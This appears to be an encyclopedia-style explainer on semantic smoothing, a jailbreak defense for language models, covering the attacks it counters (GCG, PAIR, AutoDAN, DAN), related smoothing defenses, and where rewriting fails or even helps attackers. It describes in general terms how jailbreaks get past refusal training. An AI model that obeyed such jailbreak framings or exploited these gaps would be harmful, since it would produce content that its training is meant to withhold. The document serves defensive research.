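# Semantic smoothing: defending language models against jailbreaks by rewriting a prompt several ways and voting on the results

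## Jailbreaks, refusals and the idea of smoothing

Semantic smoothing defends large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, against prompts that people or programs write to draw out harmful answers. Without changing the model, it rewrites each incoming prompt several times while trying to keep the meaning, sends every version to the model, and takes a vote on whether the model refused. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) introduced the method. It builds on an earlier mathematical technique that protects image classifiers with random noise, and on the simpler precaution of paraphrasing a prompt before the model reads it.

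### How a model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, including a lot that developers don't want a chatbot to repeat. Developers therefore add a second stage of training, called alignment. They show the model example requests with good responses, and often follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model more for responses that human raters prefer. Part of this training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, typically with a stock apology and a statement that it cannot help.

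Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) warn in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that a model trained to refuse using only harmful prompts soon refuses everything, including harmless questions. They instead mixed harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal, into ordinary instruction data at a rate of one in five. After this training, the share of plain harmful requests that Alpaca-7B, a small open model, answered fell from 95 to 89 percent. With an optimized attack string attached, the model still answered 95 percent. This was light training on a weak model, and commercial chatbots refuse far more reliably. Still, the result shows that a model can learn to refuse a request in its usual wording and go on answering the same request in another form, which is the gap that jailbreaks exploit.

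### Kinds of jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse. Token-level attacks leave the harmful request readable and add a string optimized by a computer search. (A token is the unit of text a model reads, a word or a piece of one.) The string usually looks like gibberish, and finding it often requires access to the model's internal parameters.

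Prompt-level attacks are written entirely in readable language. The attacker may wrap the request in a fictional frame or have another language model write a persuasive version of it. One kind, the paraphrase attack, rewords the harmful request until the model no longer refuses it. These attacks are hard to counter with any defense that works by rewording, because there is no foreign string to remove and a good paraphrase keeps the harmful meaning.

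Six attacks recur in the experiments on semantic smoothing:

- GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) is a token-level attack that optimizes a nonsensical suffix.
- PAIR is a prompt-level attack in which one language model writes and revises readable jailbreaks against another.
- AutoDAN is a prompt-level attack that evolves readable jailbreaks automatically from handwritten ones.
- AutoDAN-Turbo, its successor, is a prompt-level attack by an automated agent that collects and reuses persuasion strategies.
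- PromptRS is a hybrid: a readable handwritten template carries a suffix that a random search has refined.
- DAN ("Do Anything Now") is a family of handwritten prompt-level jailbreaks, most of which ask the model to play a character without rules.

### How researchers score attacks and defenses

Every experiment needs a judge, a rule or model that labels a response as a refusal or an answer. The simplest judge searches for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". A second language model is more flexible. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2025) use GPT-3.5-turbo in the conference version of the semantic smoothing paper. Smoothing defenses also need a judge inside the defense to turn each response into a vote. A bad judge can therefore distort both the vote and the measurement of how well the defense worked.

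The attack success rate is the percentage of harmful test requests that an attack gets the model to answer. Rates from papers that use different judges or request lists are only roughly comparable.

How the attacker prepared matters at least as much as the score. In a transfer attack, researchers develop jailbreaks against the undefended model, then replay them unchanged against the same model with the defense switched on. (Elsewhere, the term also describes moving an attack from one model to another.) In an adaptive attack, the attacker works against the defended system and can adjust to the defense. A defense may do very well against transfer attacks and fail against adaptive ones, because nobody designed the replayed prompts to get past it. Ji and colleagues report transfer attack results in the main text and adaptive attack results in an appendix.

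A white-box adaptive attacker knows every part of the system, including the parameters of any model the defense uses, while a gray-box attacker knows only some of it. Jain and colleagues argue that gray-box robustness is the more sensible target for chatbots, since companies keep their parameters secret and anyone who has a model's parameters can retrain it to stop refusing.

### From noisy images to noisy prompts

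Smoothing began with image classifiers. An attacker can alter a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, and a neural network will then name the wrong object. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, studied a remedy that needs no knowledge of the network's inner workings. Take any classifier f. Make many copies of the image x, add fresh random noise to each, let f label them all, and return the most frequent label. In symbols, the smoothed classifier g is

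g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise ε is Gaussian, with its strength set by σ, and it is much larger than the attacker's alteration. One interpretation, from Cohen and colleagues, is that the noise "drowns out" the attack. A tiny change to the image barely changes the distribution of its noisy copies, so it cannot shift the vote much.

That intuition supports a proof. Suppose the winning class has probability at least p_A among the noisy copies and every other class at most p_B. Then no alteration of Euclidean length below

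R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the output of g, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Two earlier groups had proved weaker guarantees for the same procedure. Cohen and colleagues showed that theirs is the best possible without further knowledge of f.

The protection reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 labeled 67 percent of images correctly, and for 49 percent it was both correct and provably safe against alterations shorter than 0.5. Raising σ to 1.0 extended the guarantee to length 3.0, but only for 12 percent of images, and overall accuracy fell to 44 percent. Even these figures depended on training the underlying classifier to recognize noisy images.

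Text has no obvious equivalent of faint noise, because a word cannot change by one percent. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses synonyms instead. It defends text classifiers, such as programs that sort film reviews into positive and negative, against attackers who swap words for synonyms until the label changes. SAFER replaces each word at random with one of up to 100 close neighbors in meaning, repeats this many times and takes the majority label. On a set of film reviews, one such attack cut the accuracy of an ordinary classifier built on the language model BERT from 91 to 20.1 percent. The smoothed version was provably correct on 87.35 percent of reviews, whatever substitutions the attacker chose from the synonym table.

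The guarantee depends on the defender knowing that table, which Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, consider unrealistic. Their method, RanMASK, hides words at random and needs no list of synonyms. In their example, an attacker changes "I really like the movie" to "I truly like this movie" to fool a sentiment classifier. The defense makes five copies and hides two of the five words in each. The classifier labels three copies positive, one negative and one neutral, so the vote returns the right label, "positive". The attack needed both altered words, and at least one of them was hidden in most copies.

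A chatbot poses a further problem because it returns free text, so there are no labels to count. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) solves this with a judge. It makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes q percent of the characters in each, by inserting extra characters, replacing scattered ones, or replacing one continuous patch. The noise is applied to the whole prompt because the defense cannot detect whether there is an attack string or where it begins. The model responds to every copy, and the judge marks each response as a successful jailbreak or not. SmoothLLM takes the majority verdict, counting a tie as not a jailbreak, and returns a randomly chosen response that matches it. Robey and colleagues also derive a certificate for this procedure, under an assumption about how easily attack strings break.

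SmoothLLM requires no retraining, so it can be used with models that a company offers only over the internet. But without retraining, the model receives garbled text it hasn't been trained to handle, unlike the classifiers in the earlier work, which were all trained on noisy examples.

### Why character noise was not enough

Two observations lead from SmoothLLM to semantic smoothing. The first is that optimized strings are brittle. Robey and colleagues randomly changed a few characters in GCG suffixes used against two open models from 2023. Unchanged, the suffixes succeeded 98 percent of the time against Vicuna and 51 percent against Llama-2. At nearly every noise level the success rate fell by at least half, and with 10 percent of the characters changed it fell below 1 percent for some kinds of noise. (The preprint's text and figure caption differ on which kinds.) Jain and colleagues suspect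 that such strings exploit particular combinations of tokens, which would explain why changing a few characters makes them fail.

Readable attacks have no such weak point. A person can follow a story with scattered typos, and a language model largely can too. When Ji and colleagues ran SmoothLLM with scattered character replacements on Vicuna, GCG's success rate fell from 97.3 to 2.7 percent, but PAIR's fell only from 93.7 to 50.0 percent. PAIR's rate on Vicuna also halved in the original experiments by Robey and colleagues. The two groups' results for GPT-3.5 differ widely. Robey and colleagues report a 29-fold reduction, while Ji and colleagues report a fall from 76.0 to 33.7 percent. Different test requests may explain some of the gap. Both groups found that character noise makes readable attacks less successful, but how much it helps is uncertain.

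SmoothLLM also affects ordinary users. Because it returns a response to one of the noisy copies, a person with a harmless question gets an answer to a damaged version of it. Robey and colleagues found that mild patch noise (q = 5) lowered Vicuna's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 77.4 to 71.9 percent. In the test by Ji and colleagues, scattered replacements lowered the same model's score from 68.4 to 25.6 percent. Since guessing between PIQA's two options would score about 50 percent, many of the responses presumably contained no usable choice.

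Adding more noise makes this worse, and past some point, which Robey and colleagues call the incoherency threshold, it also stops helping against attacks. They found that at q = 20 the model often replied that the prompt was a series of unrelated words. The reply was harmless but contained none of the stock apologies, so a phrase-matching judge counted it as a successful jailbreak.

The claims made for SmoothLLM softened over time. An early abstract of *SmoothLLM* reported attack success rates below one percentage point on numerous models and said the defense "avoids unnecessary conservatism". The journal version, by Robey, Wong and colleagues (2025), claims improved robustness and acknowledges a small but real loss of performance on ordinary prompts.

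The defense needed a kind of noise that would break an optimized string but leave a sensible question intact. Robey and colleagues had already named paraphrasing as a candidate for future work. Semantic smoothing follows that suggestion and uses paraphrasing as one of seven kinds of rewriting.

### The single-paraphrase defense

Paraphrasing had recently been tried as a defense on its own, without a vote. Jain and colleagues borrowed the idea from image research, where some defenses use a generative model to redraw a picture, which may remove the attack. Their version has GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrase the incoming prompt and gives only the paraphrase to the protected model. An ordinary instruction should keep its meaning, but the paraphraser tends to drop a string of gibberish because it has no meaning to preserve.

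Paraphrasing the prompt cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna-7B from 79 to 5 percent, the same rate at which the model answered harmful requests with no attack attached. Paraphrasing cannot be expected to lower the rate further, because removing the suffix restores the plain harmful request, and the response then depends on the model's own refusal training. Alpaca-7B, which had hardly any refusal training, still answered 88 percent of requests after paraphrasing. Even that small improvement came from the paraphraser, which sometimes refused to reword a harmful prompt and returned an apology instead.

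The paraphraser also causes some problems. GPT-3.5-turbo occasionally answered a harmless question instead of rephrasing it, and Vicuna, given that answer as its prompt, thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues measured a loss of roughly 10 percent in response quality on ordinary instructions, and suggest paraphrasing only prompts that another detector has already flagged. The method also relies on a single randomly sampled paraphrase, so if that paraphrase preserves the attack or loses the user's question, there are no others to outvote it.

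## How semantic smoothing works, step by step

Semantic smoothing rewrites a prompt several ways instead of just one. Ji and colleagues call their algorithm SemanticSmooth. They posted a preprint in February 2024, and the conference version followed in December 2025. Both describe the same procedure and test it on Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, three models from 2023.

### The procedure

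Write F for the protected model, which turns a prompt x into a response F(x). The judge gives any response the label 1 if the model answered and −1 if it refused. T stands for a random transformation, so applying T twice to the same prompt can produce two different texts. When a prompt x arrives, the defense takes four steps:

1. It makes N rewritten copies, x(1), ..., x(N), by sampling T(x) N times.
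2. It sends each copy to the model separately and collects the responses y(i) = F(x(i)).
3. It has the judge label every response and takes the most frequent label as the outcome: z = mode(JUDGE(y(1)), ..., JUDGE(y(N))).
4. It picks one response at random, with equal chances, from those whose label matches z, and returns it: y* ~ Uniform{y(i) : JUDGE(y(i)) = z}.

The model responds only to the rewrites, not to the original prompt. If the request passes the vote, the user gets an answer to one of the rewrites, as with SmoothLLM. If it fails, the user gets the model's refusal of one of them.

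Ji and colleagues set N to 10, so a vote can tie five to five. They give no rule for ties, whereas SmoothLLM resolves them toward refusal. This matters for borderline prompts, because if each copy has an even chance of a refusal, ten copies tie in about a quarter of runs.

Ten copies may be more than the method needs. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) used a version that only summarizes the prompt to protect models that read images as well as text. The attacks in its test suite together succeeded on 81 percent of requests with five copies and 83 percent with ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The defense did badly at both settings, so this is weak evidence about cases where it works.

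The judge labels each response only by whether the model answered, so a wrong or incomplete answer counts the same as a good one. In the experiments by Ji and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo both labels the responses for the vote and scores the final response. It may make the same mistake both times, which could make the reported attack success rate too low.

### The seven transformations

The rest of the method depends on T, the transformation that rewrites the prompt. Ji and colleagues use seven transformations, sorted by how much of the prompt each one changes. Three work on single words, three on whole sentences, and one on the layout.

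**Spell check** corrects typos and grammatical errors. A GCG suffix looks full of errors, so spell check rewrites much of it. PAIR prompts and most benign prompts contain few errors and pass through almost unchanged, which makes spell check the gentlest of the seven transformations. It was less effective against GCG than this suggests. On Vicuna, it let more GCG attacks through than any other transformation except verb tense.

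**Verb tense** puts every verb into the past tense. Ji and colleagues expect it to do little against GCG because the suffixes contain few recognizable verbs. It also leaves a fictional story nearly intact. In a benign prompt, "Write a detailed review" becomes "Wrote a detailed review", which is no longer a proper instruction, but Vicuna usually still treated such text as a request.

**Synonym** replaces all verbs and nouns with words of similar meaning. This should break an attack that depends on an exact combination of tokens, but it leaves the scenario in a readable attack intact. A user who needs particular words in the answer may not get them.

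**Translate** turns the prompt into French and adds a request to answer in English. Translation removes any string of English tokens that the translator doesn't copy, but it preserves a story. Ji and colleagues chose French because all three of their models handle it well. The quality of the answer also depends on the model's French.

**Paraphrase** rewrites the prompt sentence by sentence. The instruction forbids leaving out any sentence, so the rewriting model has to turn an optimized string into some kind of prose and keep the attacker's framing. Benign requests keep most of their content but may lose their exact wording.

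The **Summarize** instruction is to write the shortest version of the prompt that omits nothing critical. Those two demands conflict, which helps when the summary leaves out a jailbreak's fictional frame as not critical, but it may leave out a user's formatting rule for the same reason. *Blind, Not Weak* found that summarizing slightly lowered refusals of borderline but harmless requests, from 26 percent without any defense to 24 percent, because the summaries softened the phrasing. That benefit did not hold on every model.

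**Format** reorganizes the prompt as a document in Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists, with sections such as "Task", "Requirement" and "Constraint". Ji and colleagues consider this the largest of the changes. It tends to move the actual request out of the surrounding text to the top, under its own heading. Like summarizing, it sometimes drops a detail that the user wanted.

Transformations that change a prompt more generally remove more of an attack, but also more of a legitimate request. Ji and colleagues note that other transformations could be added to the seven. Later work has mostly kept the same set. For example, *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) deliberately damages the prompt, then uses all seven to repair it.

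### Who does the rewriting, and where the randomness comes from

The protected model rewrites its own input. For each transformation, Ji and colleagues wrote a short instruction with a few guidelines, such as keeping the original intent. The defense inserts the user's prompt into a labeled field below the instruction and asks the model to return the rewrite in another labeled field, so a program can extract it. The defense requires no second model or extra training, though an operator could use a separate rewriter, as *Blind, Not Weak* did.

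The rewriting step requires a model that can tell text it should edit from instructions it should follow. Llama-2 had trouble with this, so Ji and colleagues had to add sentences telling it to ignore the content of the prompt and give no explanations. They also switched to a plainer input format, because Llama-2 sometimes copied the whole input object instead of transforming the text inside. They attribute Llama-2's larger loss of quality on benign requests to the same weakness.

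The choice of transformation, the wording of the rewrite, and the model's response to it can each be random. The wording varies because a language model writes each token by assigning a probability to every possible next token, then picking one at random according to those probabilities. Ji and colleagues set a parameter called top-p to 0.5, which limits the choice to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least half. If a single token has more than half of the probability, the model always picks it.

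This setting is conservative because copies made with the same transformation can be nearly identical, and with spell check they often are. If a prompt has no errors, ten spell-checked copies are identical to it, so the vote measures how consistently the model responds to the original and does nothing to disrupt an attack.

Reimplementations can easily change such details by accident. panda-guard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.semantic_smoothllm* (2024), a third-party implementation, makes three copies by default, omits Format and has no policy network. Its "random" setting picks one transformation at first use and applies it to all later copies. It also replaces the model-based judge with a search for stock phrases anywhere in the response. One of those phrases is "As an", so a harmless answer containing "As an example" counts as a vote to refuse. Results obtained with these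 defaults apply to a rather different defense from the one in the paper.

### Choosing a transformation for each prompt

The simplest version of SemanticSmooth uses the same transformation for all N copies. The uniform ensemble picks one of the seven transformations uniformly at random for each copy. Neither version bases its choice on the prompt, which is a drawback if summarizing suits attacks and spell check suits benign requests.

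Ji and colleagues therefore train a policy network, written π, that takes the prompt and assigns a probability to each transformation. Most of the network is an existing sentence encoder, a small network that converts text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A single linear layer then turns those numbers into seven scores, one per transformation. The resulting defense, called the policy ensemble, runs the network once per prompt and draws a transformation for each of the ten copies from the same probabilities, so the same transformation can be drawn more than once.

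Training maximizes a reward with two parts:

E[−JUDGE(F(T(x′)))] + E[CORRECT(F(T(x)))].

Here x′ is an attack, x is a benign prompt, and T is the transformation the network chooses after reading each prompt. E is the average. The first part is 1 when the model refuses a transformed attack and −1 when it answers. CORRECT is 1 when the model answers a transformed benign prompt correctly and −1 otherwise. Without the second part, the network could score well by choosing the transformations that garble prompts most.

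The network learns by trial and error. It tries a transformation, the model responds, and a standard method called policy gradient makes transformations that earned a high reward more likely for similar prompts. The training set has only 50 GCG prompts, 50 PAIR prompts and 50 benign prompts from InstFollow, a collection of requests with requirements that a program can check. The evaluation uses different prompts and includes attacks absent from training, such as PromptRS and DAN. But it also includes GCG, PAIR and InstFollow, so results on those three partly reflect the network's training on similar prompts.

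As a simplification, the training reward depends on a single rewritten copy, while the finished defense takes a vote. Training therefore needs far less computation, since each trial uses one rewrite instead of ten. Cohen and colleagues had also trained the classifier underneath their smoothed one on single noisy images. But equal gains in reward can have very different effects on the vote. Let α be the single-copy refusal probability, the chance that one random copy of a given prompt leads to a refusal. Raising α from 0.4 to 0.6 for some attack increases the chance that at least six of ten copies are refused from 17 to 63 percent. Raising it from 0.8 to 1.0 adds the same amount to the reward but increases that chance only from 97 to 100 percent. So the training gives no special weight to attacks where a small improvement would flip the decision.

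The network learned the expected division of labor. In the preprint's results on Vicuna, it favored Summarize and Format on average for attacks, especially Summarize, and leaned toward spell check and verb tense for benign prompts. The conference version omits this analysis.

To make those choices, the network has to distinguish attacks from benign prompts, so it is close to an attack detector. But if it mistakes a benign prompt for an attack, the prompt is summarized rather than refused, as it would be with an ordinary detector, and the user probably still gets an answer. An attack it fails to recognize gets only a light spell check, which may not disturb it at all.

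### A benign request and an attack, from start to finish

Ji and colleagues print shortened versions of Vicuna's responses to all seven transformations of several example prompts. The table shows four of them. The AutoDAN example comes from the preprint.

| Transformation | Poem with formatting rules | GCG example | PAIR example | AutoDAN example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell check | both rules kept | refused | answered | answered |
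| Verb tense | both rules kept | refused | answered | answered |
| Synonym | closing line changed | answered | answered | answered |
| Translate | both rules kept | refused | answered | answered |
| Paraphrase | both rules kept | refused | answered | refused |
| Summarize | section labels lost | refused | refused | refused |
| Format | section labels lost | refused | refused | refused |

The benign request is for a poem about missing classes. The poem must have four labeled sections and end with the exact line "Can I get my money back for the classes I missed?" In the first step, the defense rewrites this request. The Spell check and Verb tense transformations leave it unchanged. Translate puts everything except the closing line into French. Synonym changes the closing line to "Can I reclaim the funds expended on the classes I have missed?" Summarize and Format keep the closing line and the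 number of sections but drop the requirement to label them.

Vicuna then writes a poem for every copy. The judge marks all of them as answers, so z is 1 and the vote is unanimous. The defense then returns one of the poems at random, but three of the seven break a rule that the user set. If each transformation always behaved as it did here, the uniform ensemble would return a correct poem four times out of seven. The vote can't filter out the incorrect poems because the judge checks only for refusals. The policy network can help by choosing spell check and verb tense as the transformations.

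In an example attack, the attacker takes a request that Vicuna would normally refuse and presents it as fiction. The prompt tells the model to play an investigator who suspects a crime and must describe how the culprit could have done it. Without a defense, Vicuna complies.

The rewriting step produces seven versions of the story. Most keep the investigator, and Vicuna answers all of these. The past-tense copy puts the role into the past, the French copy translates it, and the paraphrase describes it in other words. Summarize and Format drop the role and present the problem directly as a task, and Vicuna refuses both. Small differences in wording evidently matter too, because Vicuna refused a separate paraphrase that also kept the investigator. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote that paraphrase, which Ji and colleagues used to test the single-paraphrase defense.

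The outcome depends on how the defense chooses its transformations. Assume again that each one always gives the result in the table. Under the uniform ensemble, a random copy then gets a refusal with probability α = 2/7, and the chance that at least six of ten copies do is about 4 percent (about 13 percent if ties count as refusals). Voting does worse here than a single random rewrite because it amplifies whichever outcome is more likely. Now suppose that the policy network responds to the attack by giving Summarize and Format a combined probability of 80 percent. Then α is 0.8, and the defense refuses in about 97 percent of runs. These numbers are illustrative and based on one example.

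Voting handles cases like the GCG example well. Six of the copies lead to refusals, and one gets through because Synonym happened to replace the bluntest words in the request with milder ones. A defense that used a single rewrite could have produced that copy, but with ten rewrites it is very unlikely to decide the outcome.

### Where the rewriting can fail

The examples point to several weaknesses. The first is that the rewriting model has to read the attack, and text that can persuade a model to answer a harmful request might also persuade it to ignore its editing instructions. The extra sentences that Ji and colleagues needed for Llama-2 suggest that a model can easily obey a text it was asked to edit, even when no attacker is trying to make that happen. Using the protected model as its own rewriter adds to the risk because both calls then have the same weaknesses.

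The rewriter may also return an apology instead of a rewrite, as the paraphraser used by Jain and colleagues sometimes did. The effect depends on the software. If the rewriter's output lacks the expected field markers, panda-guard keeps only the last character and sends it to the model as the user's prompt. A harmful request probably gets no useful answer this way, but the vote then reflects the model's response to a single character, such as a full stop, instead of the request. The same can happen to a borderline benign request.

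A deeper problem is that a faithful rewrite preserves whatever is in the prompt. Under all the instructions for larger changes, the rewriter must keep the original intent or leave out nothing important, with no exception for manipulative content. Ji and colleagues write that summarizing "can potentially" remove a fictional frame, but in their own illustration it only partly does. The summary cuts a passage explaining that crime is legal in the story's world, but keeps the fictional character and an instruction to begin the answer with a compliant phrase.

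*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defenses that work on the input, takes this argument further. It argues that for a readable attack, "the attack is the meaning", so a rewrite that preserves the meaning also preserves the attack. The copies of one prompt should then nearly all get refusals or nearly all get answers. The audit found this pattern when it ran semantic smoothing with seven copies. Voting then loses most of its benefit, because the extra copies mainly repeat the first one's verdict.

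The argument is a bit too strong as a general claim. "Meaning" covers both what the attacker wants and how the attacker presents it, and a rewrite can keep the request while dropping the presentation. Summarize and Format dropped the investigator story and kept the request, and Vicuna refused. Rewriting works less well against a paraphrase attack, which has no such story to remove. Nothing in it prompts the rewriter to restore the blunt wording that the model learned to refuse.

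Rewriting can even help an attacker by changing a request from a phrasing the model refuses to one it answers, as the synonym copy did in the GCG example. *Breaking the Assumptions* reports a similar effect across many prompts. With semantic smoothing on, attack success rose by 8 percentage points on Phi-4 and 6.5 on Granite, the two models that were already vulnerable, and stayed at or near zero on the resistant ones. The increases are modest and may partly be noise, but the defense did not lower the attack success rate on those two models.

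Translation carries this risk because refusal training may be weaker in languages other than English. Attackers already exploit languages with little training data; French is safer than those, but not perfectly safe. In one of the preprint's experiments, AutoDAN attacks on Llama-2 succeeded on 40 percent of requests when the defense translated every copy, compared with 36 percent with no defense. That is a difference of two requests out of 50, too small to show that translation made the attacks more effective, but translation gave no visible protection. How much a transformation helps depends as much on the model as on the transformation, so an operator would have to measure it again for each new model.

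### Turning gibberish into readable requests

Ji and colleagues found that their rewriters tended to turn a GCG suffix into ordinary language and add it to the request as an extra demand, rather than drop it. Jain and colleagues had expected a paraphraser to drop the suffix.

In one case, the suffix contained scraps of words about laughter and mathematics. Vicuna's paraphrase asked for the harmful instructions "using mathematical concepts as a humorous approach". Vicuna's response to the original, unreadable prompt had stated that it would use mathematical equations in a humorous way. The model seemed to have treated the gibberish as a request for a style, and the paraphrase made that request explicit.

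To test whether this holds more widely, Ji and colleagues ran a study with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They combined the same harmful request with two different GCG suffixes and had Vicuna rewrite both prompts. Each worker saw the two rewrites next to Vicuna's response to one of the original attacks, and had to decide which rewrite came from that attack. Guessing would be right half the time. The workers chose correctly 62 percent of the time for spell check, 74 percent for Paraphrase and 68 percent for Summarize.

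So the rewrites carry some information about how the model understood the suffix, though far from perfectly. Ji and colleagues don't report how many judgments each percentage is based on. If it was around 100, the spell check figure is about two and a half standard errors above chance, which is suggestive, and the Paraphrase figure is much more secure. The sample questions in the workers' instructions offer three and four candidates instead of two. If some of the real questions did too, guessing would score below 50 percent, and the results would be somewhat stronger than they look.

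Ji and colleagues also sorted 100 paraphrased GCG prompts by hand. In 25, the suffix had become a demand about the output format, and in 23, a demand involving programming code. Another 17 asked for a change of tone, 10 for a role or fictional setting, and 8 for another language. The suffix disappeared completely in only 17. Handwritten and model-written jailbreaks use the same kinds of demands, so the researchers suggest that GCG arrives at familiar strategies in unreadable form. They caution that code may come up so often because many of the test requests involve software.

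Readability measurements are consistent with this. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and it is lower for ordinary prose. The GCG prompts averaged 8.29 on Vicuna, compared with 2.95 for the same requests without a suffix. Rewriting lowered the average to between 3.01 (Format) and 5.21 (Synonym), a drop of 37 to 64 percent. Ji and colleagues report a minimum drop of 41 percent, but their own Synonym figure gives 37 percent.

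It is less clear that the rewrites reveal why GCG works. Vicuna wrote both the rewrites and the responses, and it saw the same recognizable word fragments each time. That alone could explain why both mention mathematics, while something else in the suffix switched off the refusal. Paraphrasing every copy also cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 97.3 to 15.3 percent. The drop should have been small if the suffix worked only by demanding humor or code, since the readable version keeps that demand. Rewriting thus seems to leave a harmful request in plain language with an odd stylistic instruction, and to lose most of what made the model answer.

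## Variants of the transformation and of the voting rule

Researchers have varied how semantic smoothing changes the prompt, what it scores, how it combines the scores, and what it returns to the user. Some of these variants come from later papers, and others are as old as semantic smoothing.

### Damaging the prompt and then repairing it

Character noise garbles the prompt, and a faithful rewrite may preserve the attack. Two defenses try to avoid both problems by damaging the prompt and then repairing it. They borrow the idea from image research, where a cleaning step removes most of the noise from each copy before classification.

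Ji and Hou, who led the work on semantic smoothing, also led *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024), which describes a version called SelfDenoise. The defense masks a random share of the words in each copy of the prompt and asks the protected model to fill the gaps with fluent text that keeps the meaning. The model then responds to the completed copies, and a vote decides the result. When more than 60 percent of the words are masked, the defense deletes the gaps instead, because filling so many would produce a different sentence.

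The repair step clearly helps with ordinary accuracy. Alpaca classified 89 percent of film reviews correctly with no defense, 84 percent with masking alone and 90 percent with masking and repair. The gain against jailbreaks is less certain. With 5 percent of the words masked, Vicuna-13B refused 64 percent of adaptive PAIR attacks with repair and 40 percent without it, but at 15 and 30 percent masking the difference was only two points. Ji and colleagues counted only explicit refusals as successes, so a confused but harmless reply to a damaged prompt counted against the defense. This scoring favors any method that repairs its text. *CluCERT* (2025), a related method for classifiers, replaces masked words with alternatives of similar meaning.

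Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing combines SmoothLLM's damage with semantic smoothing's rewrites. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change q percent of each, by inserting, swapping or overwriting characters or by inserting, deleting or substituting words.
2. Repair each copy with one of the seven semantic transformations, chosen at random or by a small policy network.
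3. Send the repaired copies to the model and have a judge label each response as an answer or a refusal.
4. Accept the request only if more than half of the responses are answers, so a tie means refusal.

The defense combines character changes and word changes because the former worked better against GCG and the latter against PAIR, and an operator can't know which attack to expect.

Lin and colleagues argue that the repair doesn't simply undo the damage, because the damage touches a few scattered places while the repair rewrites the whole prompt. Their printed examples only partly support this. One benign request asks for a letter written entirely in lowercase. Vicuna broke that rule when given the damaged copy and followed it when given the repaired one, so the repair helped in this case. But in both attack examples, Vicuna had already refused the damaged copy. The repaired PAIR prompt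 also still contains the attacker's story about a security expert and an employer, so removing that story can't explain the refusal.

They also plotted several prompts before and after processing, using numerical representations of the text. The prompts on which the defense failed had moved further than those on which it succeeded, which is odd because their theory assumes that more change brings more refusals. A handful of prompts is too few to settle the matter, but distance from the original text may be a poor measure of how much of an attack the processing has removed.

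### Adding noise inside the model

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, before processing it. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) introduced RESTA (randomized embedding smoothing and token aggregation), which alters these numbers instead of rewriting the prompt because, unlike words, they can be changed very slightly. RESTA makes ten copies of the embedded prompt and adds random noise to the part the user wrote, leaving the operator's instructions unchanged.

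Hase and colleagues tried four kinds of noise. Write e for an embedding, ‖e‖ for its length and z for a list of random Gaussian numbers, of which z₁ is the first:

- e + z moves the embedding in any direction.
- e + z₁ · e/‖e‖ moves it only along its own direction.
- e + z ⊙ e/‖e‖ multiplies z and e/‖e‖ number by number, so larger entries get more noise.
- The last kind removes from z whatever lies along e and adds the rest, so the noise is perpendicular to the embedding.

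The direction of an embedding may encode much of its meaning, which is the reason for testing noise that preserves it.

RESTA also uses a different voting rule. The model predicts a next token from each noisy copy, and the defense appends the most common prediction to every copy before the next round. After the first 20 tokens of the response, the model generates the rest from the original prompt, without noise or voting. Hase and colleagues rely on the known tendency of language models to continue a response as it began, whether with a refusal or with a compliant opening such as "Sure".

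RESTA needs no judge, no rewriter and no complete extra responses. But it votes on exact tokens, so refusals that begin with different words split the vote. Suppose three copies propose "I", three propose "Sorry" and four propose "Sure". Six of the ten are starting a refusal, yet "Sure" wins, and all ten copies must then continue from it. The operator also needs access to the embeddings, so RESTA can't protect a model that a company offers only as an online service.

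In experiments with Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B, RESTA generally reduced attack success with less damage to ordinary performance than SmoothLLM did. A hybrid that kept the token vote but used character noise did relatively poorly, which suggests the embedding noise contributes more than the vote.

### Working backward from the response

The defense in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) infers a new prompt from the model's response, which an attacker controls less directly than the original prompt. The protected model first responds to the original prompt. If it refuses, the user gets a fixed refusal message. Otherwise, a second model reads only the response and guesses what request could have led to it, choosing the most harmful guess if there are several. The protected model then responds to that guess. If it refuses, the user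 gets the fixed refusal message; if it answers, the user gets the original response.

This could work against the paraphrase attacks that faithful rewriting handles poorly. A harmless-sounding prompt may draw out an openly harmful answer, and the request guessed from that answer is then in the blunt terms that the model learned to refuse. It works less well if the answer itself is disguised, for example because the attacker asked for it in code or as one half of a larger text.

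A bad guess could also lead to the refusal of a harmless request. As a safeguard, Wang and colleagues measure how probable the protected model considers the start of the original response, given the guessed request:

l = (1/n) Σ log P(Oᵢ | S′, O₁, ..., Oᵢ₋₁), summed over the first n tokens.

O is the original response and S′ the guess. If l falls below a threshold, the defense discards the guess and returns O. This filter partly works against the defense. After a successful attack, S′ is a plain harmful request, and a well-trained model should assign a low probability to a compliant opening in reply. Averaging over many tokens reduces this effect, since the rest of the response is more probable once the opening words are given, but the threshold must still be low enough for such cases to reach the second check.

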